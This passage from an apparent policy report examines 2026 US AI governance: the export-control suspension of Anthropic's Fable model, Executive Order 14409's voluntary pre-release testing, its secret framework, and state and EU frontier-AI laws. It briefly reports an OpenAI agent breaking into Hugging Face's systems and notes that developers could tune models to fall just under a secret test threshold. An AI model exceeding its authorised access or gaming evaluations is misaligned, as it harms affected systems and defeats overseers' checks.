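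Foreign defenders had to wait longer for access, so some of the June order's effect lasted after the order ended. Project Glasswing had expanded to more than 15 countries in June, but in September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on wider access.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters usually concern specific foreign buyers, such as Chinese firms that might contribute to weapons programmes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

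The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

The main legal objection is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreign user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, and the bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that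 power.

Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to a transfer, because users can extract the model's abilities from its answers through distillation. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Experts can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories use distillation to extract its models' abilities.

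The scope of the order is harder to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but it concerned a few countries, while the order also covered a British bank and a Canadian programmer living in Seattle. The members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later said that, unlike licences, "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from other departments.

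Export law is also poorly suited to this danger because it restricts access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, all Americans, including criminals, could have kept using Fable with its supposedly broken safeguards, while foreign companies trying to repair their software would have lost access. The order stopped all misuse of Fable only because Anthropic could not separate users by nationality and had to suspend access for everyone.

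In the government's defence, it had no law for quickly stopping an unsafe release, and compliance with the executive order the president signed on 2 June was voluntary. Officials who believed that a cyberweapon had been released had to use the powers they had. They could have limited the damage by stating their evidence and the condition for lifting the suspension, even if only to Anthropic. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could in future publish a control based on technical criteria, so that every developer knows which models it covers.

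A court may never decide whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The Dutch appeal court in the dispute over Fouchier's H5N1 paper declined to interpret the export rules because he had already received his licence, and an American court might similarly find nothing left to decide. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the executive order. Developers therefore have a strong reason to join the process, although the legal power behind his warning is doubtful.

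## US government testing of AI models before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It invites AI developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. This is the voluntary process that Jeffrey Kessler of Commerce's export-control office wanted companies to follow. The order gives officials no power to approve or block a release, and the detailed testing rules are secret.

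### From CAISI's agreements to the June order

CAISI was already examining models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

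Officials were drafting a broader policy at the same time. According to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), Trump postponed a ceremony for an earlier version in May because he worried that it would weaken the United States' technological edge, then signed a revised order less than two weeks later. The main change was the length of the government's early access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

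### How the order works

The text, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, sets out a process that a developer can choose to enter:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Agencies assess the model's cyber abilities with a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it has passed a threshold.
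3. If it has, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. The public release follows, and the order sets no length for the partners' period, so the public might wait much longer than a month.

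The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop the test and the framework for using it. They had to consult several other offices, including NIST, the standards institute that CAISI is part of. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

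The NSA is a sensible choice in that few organisations know more about breaking into computers. But it also breaks into the computers of foreign targets, and a model that finds unknown flaws would be very useful for that work. The order calls for rules on how the government may use the models it receives, and a developer would want to read those rules closely before handing over a model.

The order also addresses the shortage of repairs that Project Glasswing exposed. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, checks the findings and helps distribute patches. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

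The order's section on frontier models explicitly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releases. Officials keep their powers under other laws, however, and ten days later Commerce used export law to suspend access to Fable 5.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

The agencies finished the framework on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day staff went through it with invited companies, and the administration told them it would not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia took part and that the meetings covered open-source models. It was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether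 a foreign government could.

AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details of the White House AI framework. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that companies had commented on a draft but could not scan or photograph the final text at the August meeting, and afterwards relied largely on memory.

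On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to the president asking for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished the following day (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued to enforce a request for government records about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government then handed over 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

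*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked officials in October how much the industry had influenced the framework. The White House appears not to have published it by early December, four months after finishing it.

### What secrecy protects

The White House declined to comment when Axios reported the plan not to publish, so its reasons mostly have to be inferred. There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret. A company that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worried American officials most.

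The case for classifying the test does not extend to the procedure. The order requires the test to be classified, but not the framework. Publishing who can apply, how long a decision takes and how a company can dispute it would not help anyone carry out an attack. In its letter, the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology accepts that the government may need to withhold some portions, and asks for the standards, structure and operational details. This is a modest request, much like the one GAO made about P3CO's anonymous reviewers.

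The letter's claim that the framework has a "power to deny or restrict access for the general public" is less convincing, because the order gives no such power. But the mistake is hard to avoid when the signatories cannot read the framework, and publishing the framework would settle the question.

Secrecy also makes the results harder to use. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will not know which companies are covered, what criteria the evaluators apply or who the trusted partners are. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model would therefore learn nothing from the fact that the government had tested it. The public may know less than before. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried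 out the order.

Even participating companies have reason to be dissatisfied. If a company and officials disagree about what the company agreed to, only the officials will have the text. Anthropic and officials already disagreed in June about what had happened before the suspension. Axios' sources said in September that it was still unclear which models were covered, and one summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". They said it was also unclear how a company should approach the government and who would review its model.

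### How voluntary the process is

The administration presents cooperation as the purpose of the policy. The order's opening section says the administration will not stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the policy a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. A voluntary scheme also has a practical advantage, since officials could begin within two months, while a licensing law would have needed Congress.

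Companies take part in testing to learn what the government's hackers can do with a model before criminals try, and to reduce the chance of a surprise after launch. They also have reasons to keep it voluntary, since a required review would delay sales and every additional person with access could leak a valuable model.

Under any voluntary scheme, the developer with the most worrying model can stay out. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that firms left out of the August briefing might not volunteer because they do not know what they would be agreeing to.

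The government can achieve a good deal by asking companies to cooperate. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that a formal power to block releases may not always be necessary. A limited release gives officials and selected users time to find problems while the company can still correct its safeguards.

But a company may find it hard to refuse an official who could turn to export controls instead. The order contains no standard for when the government may ask for a limited release, how long the limits should last or how a developer can object. A law would have to set these terms, and a court could review them. The present arrangement therefore has some of the force of regulation without these protections, and Ropes & Gray's analysis refers to "mandatory implications" in its title. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model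 Security* (2026) already advises developers to consider leaving time in their release schedules for government access.

The administration has since added a second voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it on 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding". At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a meeting of an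 independent board committee that reviews compliance.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and hiring an auditor is much easier than acting on an unwelcome finding.

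### Whether 30 days is the right length

A long review can hurt security as well as sales. Under the order, the government gets access before the trusted partners do, so a longer government review may leave the partners less time with the model. A 30-day government review of Mythos Preview could have used up about a fifth of the defenders' five-month head start. The government could reduce this loss by testing a model while its developer is still training it, or by giving the partners access before the 30 days end.

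The 90-day review in the May draft could also have left officials still examining one version of a model when the next was ready. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5.

Fourteen days might be enough to run an automated set of hacking challenges, but not to repeat a surprising result or to look hard for ways around a model's safeguards. Thirty days seems a reasonable compromise for cybersecurity, but it is much too short for some other tests, such as laboratory trials like the eight-week one with novices.

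### Cyber ability without biology

Under the order, a model becomes "covered" because of its cyber capabilities. The order does not provide for designating models that could help someone make a biological weapon, although AI companies set capability thresholds for biology as well. The largest general-purpose models tend to be good at both biology and hacking, so most models that would concern a biologist will probably be covered anyway. The order is more likely to miss a specialised biology model, which might design proteins very well but be unable to hack.

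There are reasons to begin with cybersecurity. The order came after Mythos Preview, whose abilities officials could observe directly. The NSA can test such abilities quickly and safely on its own computers. Early access is also more useful in cybersecurity than in biology, because fixing software takes much less time than developing a vaccine.

Yet government testing might add more in biology than in cybersecurity, because companies can do less for themselves. They can hire hackers and build realistic networks to attack, but they cannot see classified intelligence about which groups want biological weapons and where those groups have got stuck. That intelligence would help testers judge whether a model removes an obstacle that matters. CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical risks, so it could examine them under its separate agreements, but the public cannot tell how much of this work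 it does.

In October 2026 the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk covering three areas, including biosecurity, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

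### Small developers and open weights

Secrecy is hardest on developers who were not part of the discussions. The coalition warns in its letter that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and let them shape the rules in their own favor. A large company can plan around the government's expectations, while a small one whose model turns out to be unexpectedly good at hacking may not know that the model has crossed a threshold, or whom to ask.

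Few small developers today can afford to train a model that would be covered. But the cost of matching any given ability falls quickly, as Toner argues, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover more developers. They therefore need to know whether the threshold will rise.

Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-weight models were largely left out of the preview, though Nvidia, whose chief executive champions open models, attended. This seems backwards, because testing before release is most valuable for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Open-weight developers also have more at stake in the result, since the only effective precaution may be not to publish.

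The framework does not cover foreign developers who decline to join. GLM-5.3, the model that ended the defenders' head start, came from a Chinese company, and American officials could test it only after its public release, like everyone else. Strict rules for American open models might leave users choosing between a closed American model and an open Chinese one. That is a fair argument for keeping reviews short, but not for skipping them, because the government would still want to warn defenders about what was coming.

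### What binding law adds

Congress has not passed a law on any of this, but three states and the European Union have. Most of these laws require companies to plan, report or submit to audits.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
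| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Plans and reports like California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement for these models since August 2026 | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Not in advance, but regulators can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

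SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from biology as well as cybersecurity. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each developer writes its own framework and must then follow it. If it promises not to release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, breaking that promise is illegal. The developer can change the framework first, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

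New York came closer to regulating releases directly. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state dropped that rule when it amended the act to more closely match California's law. The remaining provisions require faster reporting and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes.

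The Illinois law was the first in any state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike a published plan alone, an audit can catch a company that does not follow its plan. But an annual audit will mostly cover models already on sale.

State law also has a gap for incidents involving models that have not been released. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reports that state laws do not cover this incident, and that the White House framework has no process for reporting such incidents publicly. California, for example, counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

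The EU's rules go furthest. They presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. The duties also apply to open-weight models above the threshold. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the EU's public criteria with the classified American test. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it without consulting an intelligence agency.

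A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model in Europe. But if the Commission finds a serious problem, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall of an open-weight model can remove the official download but not the copies people already have.

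The EU therefore has roughly the power that American officials lacked in June. Developers know in advance which law applies and can challenge a decision in court. But the Commission has no right to a private 30-day look at a model, which the American framework offers. A government that wants both early warning and the power to act on it would need access before release and a published standard for what officials may do if the tests go badly.
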